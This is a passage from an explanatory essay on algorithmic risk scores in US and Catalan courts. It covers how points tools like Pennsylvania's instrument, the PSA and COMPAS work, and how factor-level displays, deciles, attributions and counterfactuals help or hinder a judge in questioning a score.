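# Risk Scores and Factor-Level Explanations in Court: What Lets a Judge Question an Algorithm's Output

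## How a risk score is made and where judges meet it

A risk assessment instrument is a statistical tool that estimates how likely a person is to do something a court wants to prevent, usually committing another crime or missing a court date. Courts in the United States use these tools when deciding whether to release someone before trial and, in some states, when sentencing. Parole boards use them too. The output is a composite score, a single number or label that combines several facts about the defendant, such as age and the number of prior convictions. These facts are called factors. How far a judge can question the score depends partly on how much of the arithmetic behind it the judge can see.

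*The Intuitive-Override Model*, an interview study by DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues of judges who use a pretrial tool, traces the arithmetic behind risk scores to 1928, when Burgess worked with the Illinois parole board on an instrument that added up 21 yes-or-no factors. Software now does the adding, but the two public tools described below still produce sums that a person could check on paper.

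### From past cases to points and bands

To build a points tool, developers need records of people whose later conduct is already known. The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing, a state agency, used records of 131,055 people sentenced between 2004 and 2006, early enough to follow each person for three years. According to its *Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument* (2019), analysts first tested each factor separately for a link with reoffending. They then ran a logistic regression, a model that estimates how much each factor changes the odds of an outcome while the other factors stay fixed. The tool uses the factors that best predicted reoffending. Each factor's weight is the number of points it can add to the score, and factors more strongly linked to reoffending have larger weights.

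Scoring a new defendant takes no statistics at all. If *p*₁ is the number of points for the defendant's age, *p*₂ the number for prior convictions and so on, the score is

*S* = *p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₖ

for a tool with *k* factors. What the total means again comes from past cases. The Pennsylvania Code's *Preliminary provisions* tie the probability of reoffending to the proportion of people in a risk category who went on to reoffend. A score is therefore a statement about a group of earlier defendants who resemble this one on a handful of factors, and nothing outside those factors can move it.

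The last step is to divide the scale into risk bands, ranges of scores that share one label. Pennsylvania's commission first placed the cutoffs one standard deviation below and above the average score, which put about 16% of people in the low band and 16% in the high one. The commission liked this rule because it could set cutoffs without having to weigh false alarms against missed reoffenders. A team of master's students at Carnegie Mellon University reviewed the tool and found that 48% of the people it classed as high risk did not reoffend, while only 16% of those it classed as low risk did reoffend. The students wanted the state to use only the low-risk category, or at least to raise the high-risk cutoff from 10 points to 12.

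The commission replied that only a third of the sample had reoffended, so low-risk predictions would be right more often than high-risk ones by chance, and that the tool had identified 77% of those who did reoffend. The table behind this exchange splits 45,852 people almost evenly into low and high risk, so the 48% appears to describe a two-way division of the scale, not the narrow band at the top. The commission kept the high-risk band but raised its cutoff to 12, which reduced it from roughly 16% of people to slightly less than 5%. A defendant with 10 or 11 points moved from high risk to typical risk, though the facts of the case had not changed. Cutoffs are therefore partly a policy choice, even when a statistical rule supplies the starting point.

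### Two points tools and a commercial one

Pennsylvania's Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument is the clearest example of a score made for sentencing. A 2010 statute required the state to adopt one, and the tool took effect on 1 July 2020, according to the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing's *Risk Assessment* page. It has seven factors:

- age
- gender
- number of prior convictions
- types of offence among those prior convictions
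- type of the current offence
- more than one current conviction
- any prior finding of guilt in juvenile court

The score runs from 0 to 18. Pruss (2023), in *Ghosting the Machine*, an interview study of Pennsylvania judges, reports that defendants under 21 receive 5 points for age and those over 49 receive none. Men receive 1 point for gender. Scores below 5 are low risk (about 18% of people), 5 to 11 typical (about 78%) and 12 or more high (about 4%). A 20-year-old man therefore starts with 6 points from age and gender alone, and no defendant under 21 can be rated low risk.

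The point for gender shows that a small weight can have a large effect on which risk band people fall in. In the commission's data, 35% of men and 26% of women reoffended. When the commission's staff tested the tool without the gender point and with the older high cutoff of 10, the share of women in the low band fell from 30.5% to 17.3%, and the share in the high band rose from 7.9% to 14.0%. Men's results did not change. The commission kept the factor because of these results, although critics had raised constitutional objections.

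The tool's predicted outcome is also narrower than "reoffend" suggests. It is a new arrest in Pennsylvania, within three years of release or the start of a community sentence, that ends in a conviction. Federal and out-of-state charges do not count. A typical-risk score leads to no recommendation, while a low or high score puts the same recommendation on the judge's form, to obtain additional information. The judge sees this recommendation but not the score.

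The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is used earlier in the case. It estimates whether a person released before trial will miss a hearing, be arrested again, or be arrested again for a violent offence. The philanthropic foundation Arnold Ventures funded its development, and dozens of jurisdictions use it (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026, *Triage Score*). DeMichele and colleagues, relying on unpublished material, report that its developers analysed datasets from seven states and the federal courts, averaged hundreds of measures of how strongly each factor was associated with each outcome, and kept the strongest factors. To be included in the violence flag, a factor had to double the probability of failure.

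The points appear in *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), a guide from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, which helps courts use the tool.

| Factor | Missed hearing | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger at arrest | – | 2 | – |
| Current offence is violent | – | – | 2 (3 if aged 20 or younger) |
| Another charge pending at arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | – | 1 | – |
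| Prior felony conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior conviction of either kind | 1 | – | 1 |
| Prior violent convictions | – | 1 for one or two, 2 for more | 1 for one or two, 2 for more |
| Missed hearings in past two years | 2 for one, 4 for more | 1 for one, 2 for more | – |
| Missed hearing longer ago | 1 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | – | 2 | – |
| Highest possible total | 7 | 13 | 7 |

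The point totals for missed hearings and new arrests are then converted to scores from 1 to 6. For missed hearings, a total of 0 becomes a score of 1, 1 becomes 2, 2 becomes 3, 3 or 4 becomes 4, 5 or 6 becomes 5, and 7 becomes 6. For new arrests, 0 becomes 1, 1 or 2 becomes 2, 3 or 4 becomes 3, 5 or 6 becomes 4, 7 or 8 becomes 5, and 9 to 13 becomes 6. The violence flag appears at 4 points or more.

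Suppose police arrest a man of 22 for a non-violent offence while he has another charge pending. He has one misdemeanor conviction, for which he served no time, and he missed one hearing last year. On the missed-hearing scale, he gets 1 point for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction and 2 for the missed hearing, and his total of 4 converts to a score of 4. On the new-arrest scale, he gets 2 points for his age, 3 for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction and 1 for the missed hearing, and his total of 7 converts to a score of 5. He has 2 points towards the violence flag, too few to trigger it.

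Now suppose the pending charge is a clerical error, because a court had dismissed it before the arrest. Without it, the new-arrest total falls to 4 and the score drops from 5 to 3. The missed-hearing total also falls, from 4 to 3, but both totals convert to the same score. In most jurisdictions, local staff look up the factors in databases, so such errors can enter before any calculation starts. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbids merging the three results into one. It also forbids scoring by hand, to avoid human error, but automated scoring only prevents mistakes in the addition and doesn't correct a wrong entry.

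PSA scores are calculated the same way everywhere, but recommendations differ because each jurisdiction writes its own matrix pairing combinations of scores with conditions of release. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (Yacoby, Green and colleagues, 2022) explains that local courts, prosecutors and public defenders choose the pairings together, taking into account their own policy goals, statutes and resources. New Jersey's matrix ranges from release on the defendant's own recognizance (a promise to return, with no bail) to much more restrictive conditions, and its instructions recommend against release on a murder charge whatever the scores. A judge who disagrees with a recommendation may therefore be disagreeing with the prediction or with the local policy, and would need to ask different questions about each.

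A judge cannot recalculate a score from COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial product of Northpointe, now Equivant. *Pretrial Assessments*, a paper from NAPSA, the professional association for pretrial services, quotes an evaluation according to which the company "refuses to share the factors, weights, scaling, and detailed validations". In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a challenge to the use of COMPAS at sentencing, the Wisconsin Supreme Court described the COMPAS report as a bar chart with three bars, for pretrial, general and violent reoffending, each on a scale of 1 to 10.

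Much of the public argument over risk scores has been about this tool. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared its predictions with outcomes and reported large racial disparities in its errors. Other researchers analysed similar data with a different measure of bias and found none. Such studies can test the scores of thousands of people at once, but they cannot show which facts produced a particular defendant's score.

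### Release, sentencing and parole

Pretrial release is the fastest of the three decisions. The defendant is still legally innocent, and the judge has to decide whether he is likely to come back to court and stay out of trouble until then. DeMichele and colleagues write that judges make dozens of these decisions in a single session, usually with limited information. In the four Utah counties that Imai and colleagues studied, the judge made the first decision without a hearing. The file held the charges, a sworn statement of a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, and whatever criminal history the judge chose to look up online. In cases the researchers picked at random, it also held the PSA. When a file has so little in it, a risk report can be a large part of what the judge knows.

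Sentencing follows a guilty plea or a conviction, and prediction is only one of its purposes. The commission describes Pennsylvania's sentencing guidelines as based on retribution. They set out a range of sanctions, and information about risk and treatment needs can help a judge choose among them. The judge can also wait for more facts, mainly from the pre-sentence report, in which a probation officer describes the circumstances of the offence and the defendant's character. A Pennsylvania judge may order a report at any time, and must state a reason on the record for not ordering one if the defendant could go to prison for a year or more, is under 21 or is a first-time offender. Even so, the commission found that judges ordered these reports in less than a third of cases and that their quality varied by county. Reports also take time and staff. Probation officers objected to the Pennsylvania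 tool because it would add to their workload, and Pruss names longer detention for defendants as a possible side effect.

A parole board, not a sentencing judge, decides whether someone already in prison can serve the rest of the term under supervision outside. Under the parole guidelines in the Pennsylvania Code, the recommendation depends on a risk category and a separate preparedness score, which gives one point for each favourable answer on 11 factors. The assessment draws partly on an interview with the prisoner, which the Utah judges did not have.

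In all these settings the tool is advisory. The Pennsylvania Code's *Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument standards* require courts to run the instrument, but courts need not act on the result, and the commission expressly disavows using it to increase punishment. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research likewise states that the PSA does not replace judicial discretion. A decision that departs from the tool's recommendation is called an override. In the Utah study, judges shown the PSA overrode a release recommendation by setting cash bail in 46.1% of all their cases, and agreed with a release recommendation in 18.0%.

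Much of the evidence on how judges handle risk scores comes from pretrial courts and applies only partly to sentencing. The pretrial PSA covers the period up to the end of the case and counts only the adult record, while Pennsylvania's sentencing instrument covers three years and counts juvenile findings too. DeMichele and colleagues cite a warning from the risk-assessment researchers Skeem and Lowenkamp that a tool built for one stage may produce large errors at another.

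Judges also read the score under different conditions at bail and at sentencing. A judge who skips a list of factors at a bail session may have no time for it, and might read the same list line by line at sentencing, alongside a pre-sentence report. At sentencing, prior convictions also help set the guideline range before any risk score is considered. Findings about hurried judges with thin files are therefore weak evidence about sentencing, but findings about whether judges understand what a weight or a band means are better evidence, because that understanding depends more on the judge than on the stage of the case.

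## What a judge can be shown, from a bare label to points for each factor

The same risk assessment can reach a judge as two words or as a page of arithmetic. An invented case makes the possibilities easier to compare. Suppose a state's courts use a sentencing tool with four factors:

- age: 5 points under 21, and one point less for each older age group
- prior convictions: 1 point each, up to 4
- type of current offence: 0 to 3 points, with 2 for burglary
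- juvenile record: 1 point

Scores of 0 to 5 are low risk, 6 to 10 moderate and 11 to 13 high. The defendant is 20, has three prior convictions and a juvenile record, and has pleaded guilty to burglary. His score is 5 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 11, which is high risk, but one point fewer would make it moderate. A report could present this result in at least eight ways.

| Display | What the judge reads | What stays hidden |
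|---|---|---|
| Action label | "Consider intensive supervision" | The estimate of risk, and the policy that links it to the advice |
| Risk band | "High risk" | Whether the score is 11, 12 or 13 |
| Number | 11 out of 13 | Which facts produced it |
| Number plus factor values | 11; aged 20, three prior convictions, burglary, juvenile record | How much each fact counts |
| Points per factor | 5 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 11 | The points for other ages, records and offences |
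| Feature attribution | Convictions +2.5, age +2, offence +0.5, juvenile record +0.5, compared with the average defendant | The points themselves, and often who the "average defendant" is |
| Counterfactual explanation | "Without the juvenile record, the rating would be moderate" | Other changes that would have the same effect |
| Full formula | Every possible value of every factor with its points, the cutoffs, and the rule that turns bands into advice | How the developers chose the points |

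A factor-level explanation shows the factors behind a particular score, with or without the contribution of each. The action label, the risk band and the bare number show no factors. The table orders the displays only roughly by openness, since a counterfactual can leave out more than a plain list of points does. The judge needs the records behind the factor values to discover that one of the three convictions belongs to somebody else with the same name, because no display, not even the full formula, can reveal that error.

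### Labels, bands and ranks

An action label gives a recommended step but not the estimate behind it. Pennsylvania's sentencing form gives the same advice for low and high scores, so a judge cannot tell from the advice whether the tool rated the defendant unusually safe or unusually dangerous.

A risk band shows the direction but not the distance to the cutoff. The invented defendant gets the same label as someone who scored 13 but a different one from someone who scored 10. The distance matters most when a fact is in doubt. If one of his convictions turns out to be an error, his label changes, but the same error in the record of a person with 13 points would not change the label. A judge who sees only "high risk" cannot tell which situation the case is in.

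Michigan's pre-sentence reports give COMPAS results as verbal bands. According to the Michigan Department of Corrections' *Administration and Use of COMPAS in the Presentence Investigation Report* (2017), the software scores each scale from 1 to 10, but staff report only low, medium or high for risk, and unlikely, probable or highly probable for needs such as substance abuse treatment or schooling. In the manual's sample report, on a 19-year-old convicted of carrying a concealed weapon, a grid lists eleven needs with a word beside each and a suggestion for supervision. The department intends the grid for choosing probation conditions, not for deciding between probation and prison.

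The sample grid rates substance abuse "unlikely", although the same report records daily marijuana use from the age of 15 until about the day of the arrest. It also rates criminal associates "unlikely", although police arrested the defendant with a friend after finding two handguns in the car. The probation agent noted the second conflict in the narrative. A judge who reads the whole report can notice both conflicts but can't use the grid to resolve them, because it doesn't include the answers that produced the ratings.

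The cutoffs for these labels also differ from scale to scale. In Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), a score of 5 is "highly probable" on the substance abuse scale but "unlikely" on the criminal personality scale.

Showing the number would remove that confusion but introduce another, because a COMPAS number is a decile, which is a rank. The company put the raw scores of a comparison group in order and cut the list into ten parts of roughly equal size. A defendant with a 4 is in the fourth tenth from the bottom, so about 30% of the comparison group look less risky and 60% look riskier. A judge cannot tell from the 4 how many people like him go on to reoffend. Pennsylvania's and the PSA's numbers, by contrast, are sums of points and do not depend on how other defendants scored.

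Each decile holds an equal share of people, but some deciles cover a much wider range of raw scores than others. In the guide's cutoffs for general reoffending in its composite group of 7,381 people, decile 8 runs from 0.2 to 0.4, while decile 10 runs from 0.6 to 1.9. Decile 10 is as wide as deciles 4 to 9 combined (−0.7 to 0.6). A judge could therefore see two defendants with a 10 whose raw scores are further apart than those of a defendant with a 4 and one with a 9.

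On some of the descriptive scales, by contrast, a tiny difference in raw score produces a large jump in decile. About half the group has the lowest possible raw score for history of violence, which is 1. When a tied score covers several deciles, the company assigns the lowest of them, so a raw score of 1 becomes decile 1. By the same convention, a raw score of 2 becomes decile 6, so one raw point moves a person from the bottom of the low band to the middle of the medium band.

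The rank also depends on the comparison group, so a defendant's rank can change even if his answers stay the same. Agencies must choose among the guide's eight groups, which are divided by gender and by whether people were in prison or on parole, in jail, on probation, or a mixture of these. The guide warns that in a group of highly violent offenders, a low decile for violence would not necessarily mean a low risk of violence. Wisconsin's corrections department had ranked everyone against the composite group. A draft report, *Comparison of CORE Norm Groups*, sought a better match using 17,593 local assessments from community supervision and 3,546 from prisons.

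### A chart that looks like an explanation

A sample COMPAS report from Northpointe, for a screening in 2006, fits on one page and has 22 bars. Four show the risk of violence, recidivism, failure to appear and non-compliance in the community. The other 18 cover criminal history and personal circumstances, such as "Financial Problems/Poverty", "Family Criminality" and "Criminal Personality". The page does not show the answers or weights used to calculate the scores.

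According to the company's own guide, the basic scales describe the offender and are not meant to predict anything, but it is natural to read the 18 bars as the reasons for the four. Karp (2023), in *What Even Is a Criminal Attitude?*, a study of risk questionnaires and score reports, argues that the layout encourages this reading, because the page is titled "Risk Assessment" and has no note on how to interpret it. Karp quotes a Wisconsin defence brief that made this mistake in the client's favour by taking a rating of "unlikely" for criminal personality to mean that the client's personality was unlikely to result in reoffending.

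The Michigan manual lists drug use, education and employment, alongside criminal history, among the inputs to the score for non-violent reoffending. Some topics therefore appear twice, once as a need and once within the risk score. The chart gives far more detail than a bare number, but it is not a factor-level explanation of the risk score, because a judge cannot tell from it how much any of these topics counted.

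### Factor values and points

The PSA's printout, which judges use at pretrial release, is much closer to a factor-level explanation. Imai and colleagues say it lists the scores, the values of all nine factors, the criminal history events behind those values, and the recommendation. The events are the most useful part for finding mistakes. A judge has to trust an entry that reads only "pending charge: yes", but if the printout lists the charge itself, a judge or defence lawyer who knows that a court dismissed it can see the error. The printout they describe doesn't show the points for each value, but the points table is public, so anyone can look them up in a few minutes.

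Factor values alone are enough to check a score when every factor has the same weight. The Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R), a commercial tool, has 54 equally weighted items. Its full report summarizes the answers to all 54, so a reader can in effect check the total by counting. Karp found recent cases in which courts in Alabama, Illinois, Kansas and Oklahoma considered LSI-R scores at sentencing. But judges may not receive the full report. Based on published pre-sentence reports and court filings, Karp assumes that a judge gets at most the overall score, the category scores and a few details noted by the assessor.

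Even the complete list of answers would not show that an interviewer had to decide some of them. On one LSI-R item, the interviewer rates how unfavourable the defendant is toward convention. Karp reports that in a 2003 study for Pennsylvania's parole board, assessors agreed on this item 72% of the time, below the board's minimum of 80%. On a score sheet, a point for attitude looks the same as a point for age, which comes from a date of birth.

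Virginia built its risk assessment into the sentencing paperwork. *Risk Assessment A New Approach to Sentencing Non Violent Offenders* describes an extra guidelines worksheet, Section D, which identifies people whom the guidelines would otherwise send to prison or jail but who have the lowest probability of a new felony conviction, and recommends an alternative for them. According to the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's description of its records, *Sentencing Guidelines Data*, the current form for drug and property offences records the factors that make a person eligible, the factors that go into the score, and the resulting recommendation. The recommendation to the judge and its inputs are therefore on the same form, which is unusual among the sentencing tools described here.

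Points per factor show the judge how much each value added to the score, as well as the values themselves. In the invented case, the judge learns that being 20 added 5 points to the defendant's score and that his juvenile record added 1. The judge still does not learn how the points change at other values. If the defendant turns 21 next week, he will get 4 points for age and a moderate rating, but only someone with the full table can know that.

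### Why the "main factor" depends on the comparison

A judge may reasonably ask which factor mattered most. By points the answer is age, with 5 of the 11. Feature attribution often gives a different answer. It divides a model's output among the factors relative to a chosen baseline, such as the average defendant. For a linear model, which multiplies each factor by a weight and adds the results, the contribution of factor *i* is

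*a*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *r*ᵢ)

where *w*ᵢ is the weight, *x*ᵢ the defendant's value and *r*ᵢ the baseline value. In a points tool, this is just the defendant's points for the factor minus the baseline points. The contributions always add up to the difference between the defendant's score and the baseline score.

Suppose the average defendant has 3 points for age, 0.5 for convictions, 1.5 for offence type and 0.5 for a juvenile record, and the average defendant under 21 has 5, 0.2, 1.5 and 0.7 for the same factors.

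| Factor | Points | Compared with all defendants | Compared with defendants under 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 5 | +2 | 0 |
| Prior convictions | 3 | +2.5 | +2.8 |
| Offence type | 2 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Juvenile record | 1 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Total | 11 | +5.5 | +3.6 |

Convictions move ahead of age in the third column because most defendants get some points for age but few get many for convictions. Age disappears from the last column because everyone in the comparison group is as young as he is. All three columns are correct. The points show what the tool counted, and the other columns show how this defendant differs from a particular group. If a report names a "main factor" without naming the group, the judge cannot tell whether it describes the points or a comparison, and could easily conclude that the tool ignored the defendant's youth, even though youth supplied almost half his score.

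In an additive score, a factor's points are the same whatever the other factors are, so there is only one way to split the total once the baseline is fixed. Many machine-learning models lack this advantage because they have interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. Suppose a model gives 3 points for being young, 2 for having several convictions, and 9 for both together. The extra 4 points come from the combination, and how they are divided depends on which factor is added first. If age is added first, it gets 3 points and convictions get 6. If convictions are added first, they get 2 and age gets 7. The Shapley value, a popular method, averages over the possible orders and assigns 5 to age and 4 to convictions. This split is a reasonable convention, but it is not part of the model.

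Interactions between factors also occur outside machine learning. The PSA's violence flag adds an extra point when the current offence is violent and the defendant is 20 or younger, so the point cannot be attributed to age or offence alone. A points table can show this accurately by giving the combination its own line, which is practical with one interaction but not with thousands.

Bands cause a similar difficulty even in the simplest tool. The score of 11 is the sum of the points for each factor, but the label "high" can't be divided among the factors in the same way. Removing the points for any one of the four factors would have changed the invented defendant's label to "moderate". In that sense his juvenile record mattered as much as his age, though it added only a fifth as many points.

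### The nearest case with a different result

A counterfactual explanation approaches the label directly. It is a statement of the smallest change in the factors that would have changed the tool's output. Yacoby and colleagues give the standard formula:

minimise *d*(*x*, *x*′) subject to *f*(*x*′) = *y*′

Here *x* is the defendant's actual set of factor values, *x*′ is a hypothetical set, *f* is the tool, *y*′ is the different output, and *d* measures how far apart the two sets are. The calculation picks the person most like the defendant from all the hypothetical people who would get *y*′.

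The PSA has only nine factors, so a computer can easily search every possible combination of them. Yacoby and colleagues did this to find counterfactuals for their study of pretrial judges. They kept a combination if it differed from the defendant's by a single edit, led to a different recommendation and was internally consistent. The last condition rules out impossible cases, such as a person with no prior convictions who has served a sentence for one. Because they used the final recommendation as the output, their counterfactuals covered the local policy matrix as well as the scores.

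In the invented case, the search finds four changes that would each make the defendant moderate risk: one fewer conviction, being one age group older, no juvenile record, or a less serious type of offence. If *d* counts the number of factors changed, all four are equally near. Someone has to choose which to print, and the choice affects what the judge thinks about. Printing only the juvenile record could suggest that this minor fact decided the case.

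The result also depends on where the cutoff lies. Suppose "high" began at 8 instead of 11. The defendant would then have to lose 4 points to become moderate, and age would be the only single factor that could remove that many, because convictions account for just 3. His record and the weights would be the same, but the explanation would have one possible factor instead of four. Counterfactuals are therefore good at showing how close a case is to a cutoff, which a band conceals, but poor at ranking the factors. They also require the reader to think about a hypothetical person, which the judges in this study declined to do.

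### The full formula and its equally accurate rivals

The full formula consists of the points for every possible value, the cutoffs and the rule that turns bands into advice. With the formula and the defendant's factor values, a judge can work out every other display in the table except attributions relative to an average, which also require data on other defendants. The formulas for Pennsylvania's tool and the PSA are public. COMPAS scores could in principle be almost as easy to break down by item. The company's 2012 guide gives 25 items for the general reoffending scale and 28 for the violent one, and a note describes such a scale as a linear equation. Each item's contribution to a linear equation can be calculated exactly, but judges don't have these figures because the company keeps the weights secret.

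A published formula shows how a tool turned the facts into a score, but not whether a different tool would have been just as reasonable. This problem arises with RisCanvi, which prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. The tool combines 43 factors in a logistic regression and sorts prisoners into low, medium and high risk. Its ratings inform decisions about parole and the conditions of a sentence, not the original sentence. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) uses the same factors and more than 10,000 past releases to build 78 alternative scoring models, all simple sums with whole-number weights. Their errors on the training data were within about one percentage point of the best such model found, and their gaps in error rates between groups were similarly small, so any of them would have been a plausible choice for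 the prison service.

The researchers then applied all 78 models to 1,881 people released in 2019, rating each person as likely or unlikely to return to prison. Two models picked at random gave a person the same rating 91% of the time. All the models gave the same rating for nearly 70% of people. The other 30% or so would have received a different rating from at least one model, and most of them were close to the cutoff.

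The contested cases are more uncertain than the 91% average agreement between models suggests. If *r* of *K* models rate a person as likely to reoffend, then *r*(*K* − *r*) of the *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs of models disagree. With 78 models, a 39 to 39 split means that 1,521 of the 3,003 pairs disagree, or about half. Nearly all the disagreement falls on 30% of people, so two random models would disagree about three times in ten within that group.

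Singh and Castillo prove that models with the same accuracy could disagree far more often than these did, and they cite earlier studies, including some on COMPAS data, that found substantial disagreement. They suggest that their models agreed more because each had to meet extra conditions, such as never lowering a score for an unfavourable fact. The 78 models are the researchers' own, so the comparison does not show how often the RisCanvi in actual use would disagree with the majority.

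The more troubling finding for factor-level explanations is that the weights varied widely from model to model, even where the ratings were the same. Two tools could both rate a prisoner as high risk, one mainly because of his criminal history and the other mainly because of his lack of schooling, and each could print an exact list of points. Each list would accurately show how its tool calculated the score, but it would be weak evidence about why this prisoner is likely to reoffend. Using a simple, readable model does not solve the problem, since all 78 models were simple and readable.

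Disagreement between models near the cutoff matters most to people like the invented defendant. Another tool that gave under-21s 4 points instead of 5 might predict just as well overall, but it would lower his score to 10, which is moderate risk. Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of the near-equal models produces, on the principle that doubt should favour the person who bears the consequences. In their test, this rule wrongly flagged 27.8% of those who did not return to prison, compared with an average of 43.0% for their basic scoring models. It also missed 31.1% of those who did return, compared with 17.0% for the basic models.

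## What it means to question a score

Questioning a score means checking it against the facts of the case, the law and the known limits of the tool, then deciding how much weight to give it. A judge can do this and still follow the score. One judge may doubt a score because the defendant's record contains a mistake, and another because the tool counts something that a court ought to ignore. These judges need different information, so a display that helps one can be useless to the other.

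| Question | Least display that makes it answerable | What the judge also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Is the recorded fact true? | Factor values | The records behind the values |
| May this factor be used? | Names of the factors | The law on that factor |
| Is its weight defensible? | Points per factor | Evidence on how well the factor predicts, and a view of how it bears on blame |
| Has it already been counted? | Names of the factors, plus points to see how much | The facts that set the guideline range |
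| What relevant fact is missing? | A complete list of the factors | Knowledge of the defendant's circumstances |
| What does the number mean, and how often is it wrong? | A risk band with the reoffending rate of the people in it | The outcome and period that the rate covers |

A judge doesn't need the factors to answer the last question, which is how many people rated high risk go on to reoffend. A judge who had the full formula and every factor value could work through the other five questions and still be unable to answer this one.

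### A wrong answer on a COMPAS form

Any tool that depends on many entries will sometimes use a wrong one. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, quoted in IAPA's *Stop Gambling with Black Box and Explainable Models on High-Stakes Decisions*, notes that COMPAS uses more than 130 pieces of information. If staff mistyped one entry in a hundred, she says, more than half of all surveys would contain a mistake. With 130 independent entries, the share would be 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. Fewer surveys would have a mistake that affects a particular score, about 22% for the 25 items that COMPAS's developer lists for general reoffending.

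A reader can use factor values to find such an error, but not to work out whether it matters. *Code of Silence* (2017), an article by the lawyer Rebecca Wexler in Washington Monthly, describes how Glenn Rodríguez faced this problem in a New York prison. Police arrested him at 16 for his part in an armed robbery that left a car dealership employee dead. Twenty-six years later, he had gone a decade without a disciplinary infraction, but the parole board turned him down in July 2016, citing his high COMPAS score for prison misconduct. New York's form used the official disciplinary record, but the evaluator also had to answer question 19, on whether the person appeared to have notable disciplinary issues, and Rodríguez's evaluator had ticked "yes".

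Rodríguez knew the answer was wrong, but the company kept the weights secret, so he compared reports with other prisoners. One man's answers matched his own except on question 19. Another man's "yes" changed to "no" when he was reassessed, and his score fell from 8 to 1. The staff member who had assessed Rodríguez then agreed in writing that his answer should change, but nobody issued a new score. He went back to the board in January 2017 with the old score and won parole anyway, after a commissioner remarked on how young he had been at the time of the crime.

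Wexler's shorter account in The New York Times, *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (2017), reports that he could not show how the mistake had changed his score and that nobody would fix it. The longer article is more convincing because it describes the comparisons and quotes the staff member's letter. Still, he had good evidence from other people's scores but no calculation of his own. If he had known the points for each answer, he could have shown the mistake's effect by subtraction in his first complaint. Eric Loomis faced a similar limit at sentencing. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts that the Wisconsin court held that he could verify his answers, though the company did not disclose the weights.

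The answer to Question 19 is also an opinion, which is harder to check than a conviction. Rodríguez saw reports on men who had been violent within the past two years but had low misconduct scores because their evaluators ticked "no". To test an answer like that, a judge needs to know who gave it and what evidence they based it on.

### Beliefs, friends and relatives

Whether a court may use a factor is a question about the tool, so a judge can answer it from a list of the factors' names before any defendant appears. Karp argues that courts should not be allowed to use several items in the LSI-R questionnaire, which gives points for an unfavourable attitude toward convention, for criminal acquaintances and for a criminal relative or spouse.

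Karp argues that the First Amendment bars a sentencing court from considering abstract beliefs unconnected to the offence, even as one factor among many. She also argues that adding points for relatives' crimes violates equal protection because it punishes people for their family ties. Friendships probably have weaker constitutional protection, and her objection to scoring them relies more on how badly the tools measure them. She reports that attitude and association items correlate only weakly with reoffending, that nobody has shown them to cause it, and that they have made tools less accurate. She wants reports to explain a defendant's needs in words instead of turning them into points.

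These are a scholar's arguments, not settled law. But a judge who receives only an overall score and a few category scores can't consider the arguments, because those scores don't show that the total includes a point for belief.

### Youth raises risk and lowers blame

Courts are clearly allowed to consider age, but it is hard to decide how much it should count and in which direction. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth*, Stevenson and Slobogin (2018) point out that young people are more likely to commit crimes but also less to blame for them. The US Supreme Court relied on this reduced blame when it barred the death penalty for under-18s. Sentencing practice is less consistent. Stevenson and Slobogin cite a review of about 60 studies, in which older offenders received longer sentences than younger ones in 40% of the studies and shorter ones in 57%.

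Two hypothetical defendants could get the same COMPAS score for violence for different reasons. James is 18 and is charged with marijuana possession, with a similar charge pending and one missed court date. Carl is 40 and is charged with aggravated assault. He has convictions for armed robbery and selling cocaine and has spent two years in prison. Carl's score would come mainly from his record, and James's mainly from his age. A judge who reads "high risk of violence" as a judgement of character would in effect blame James for being 18.

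Stevenson and Slobogin used 4,020 pretrial cases from Broward County, Florida, to find out how much age matters to this score. The formula is secret, so they measured how well facts about the defendants predicted the score. Age alone explained 57% of the variation in scores. The current charge and criminal history together explained about 20%, and gender and race 10%. Adding age to a model with all the other factors raised the explained share by 48 percentage points, and no other factor added more than 5. For COMPAS's general reoffending score, age alone explained only 27%.

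These figures don't show how many points a defendant gets for age. Some of age's apparent influence may come from facts missing from the data, such as employment. A share of variation also describes how scores differ across a group, not how one person's score was calculated. If every defendant were 18, age would explain none of the variation, even if it supplied most of everyone's points. Stevenson and Slobogin expect judges to react differently once they learn that age accounts for almost 60% of the variation. That might prompt a judge to examine age more closely, but a judge sentencing James needs to know how many points he got for being 18.

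Seeing the points for each factor lets a judge weigh youth as a reason for leniency against its effect on the risk score. The 20-year-old burglar in the invented case got 5 of his 11 points for age, and without them his rating would be moderate instead of high. If the judge takes two months off his sentence because he is young and then adds three because he is high risk, his youth has probably lengthened his sentence by a month, though the judge may believe it shortened it.

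### Prior convictions and double counting

Prior convictions can count against a defendant because repeated offending suggests both more blame and more risk. Stevenson and Slobogin conclude that transparency matters less here, because a judge who sees only the score is not missing a reason for leniency. Their conclusion holds for the danger they describe, but it overlooks double counting, where the same fact raises a sentence twice, once directly and once through the score.

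Suppose the burglar's three convictions raise his guideline range from 12–18 months to 18–24 months. They also add 3 points to his risk score, which raises it from 8 to 11 and changes his rating from moderate to high. If the judge then chooses 24 months because of the high rating, the convictions have both raised his range and put him at the top of it.

The second increase can be legitimate, because a legislature may want convictions to count once for blame and once for risk. It is a mistake if the guideline ranges already account for risk, or if the judge treats the score as new evidence. The factor names are enough for a judge to suspect that convictions have been counted twice, and the points show how much of the score comes from them. Subtracting those points leaves 8, but this is not a corrected estimate, because a tool built without prior convictions would have given the other factors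 different weights.

### Missing facts and misread numbers

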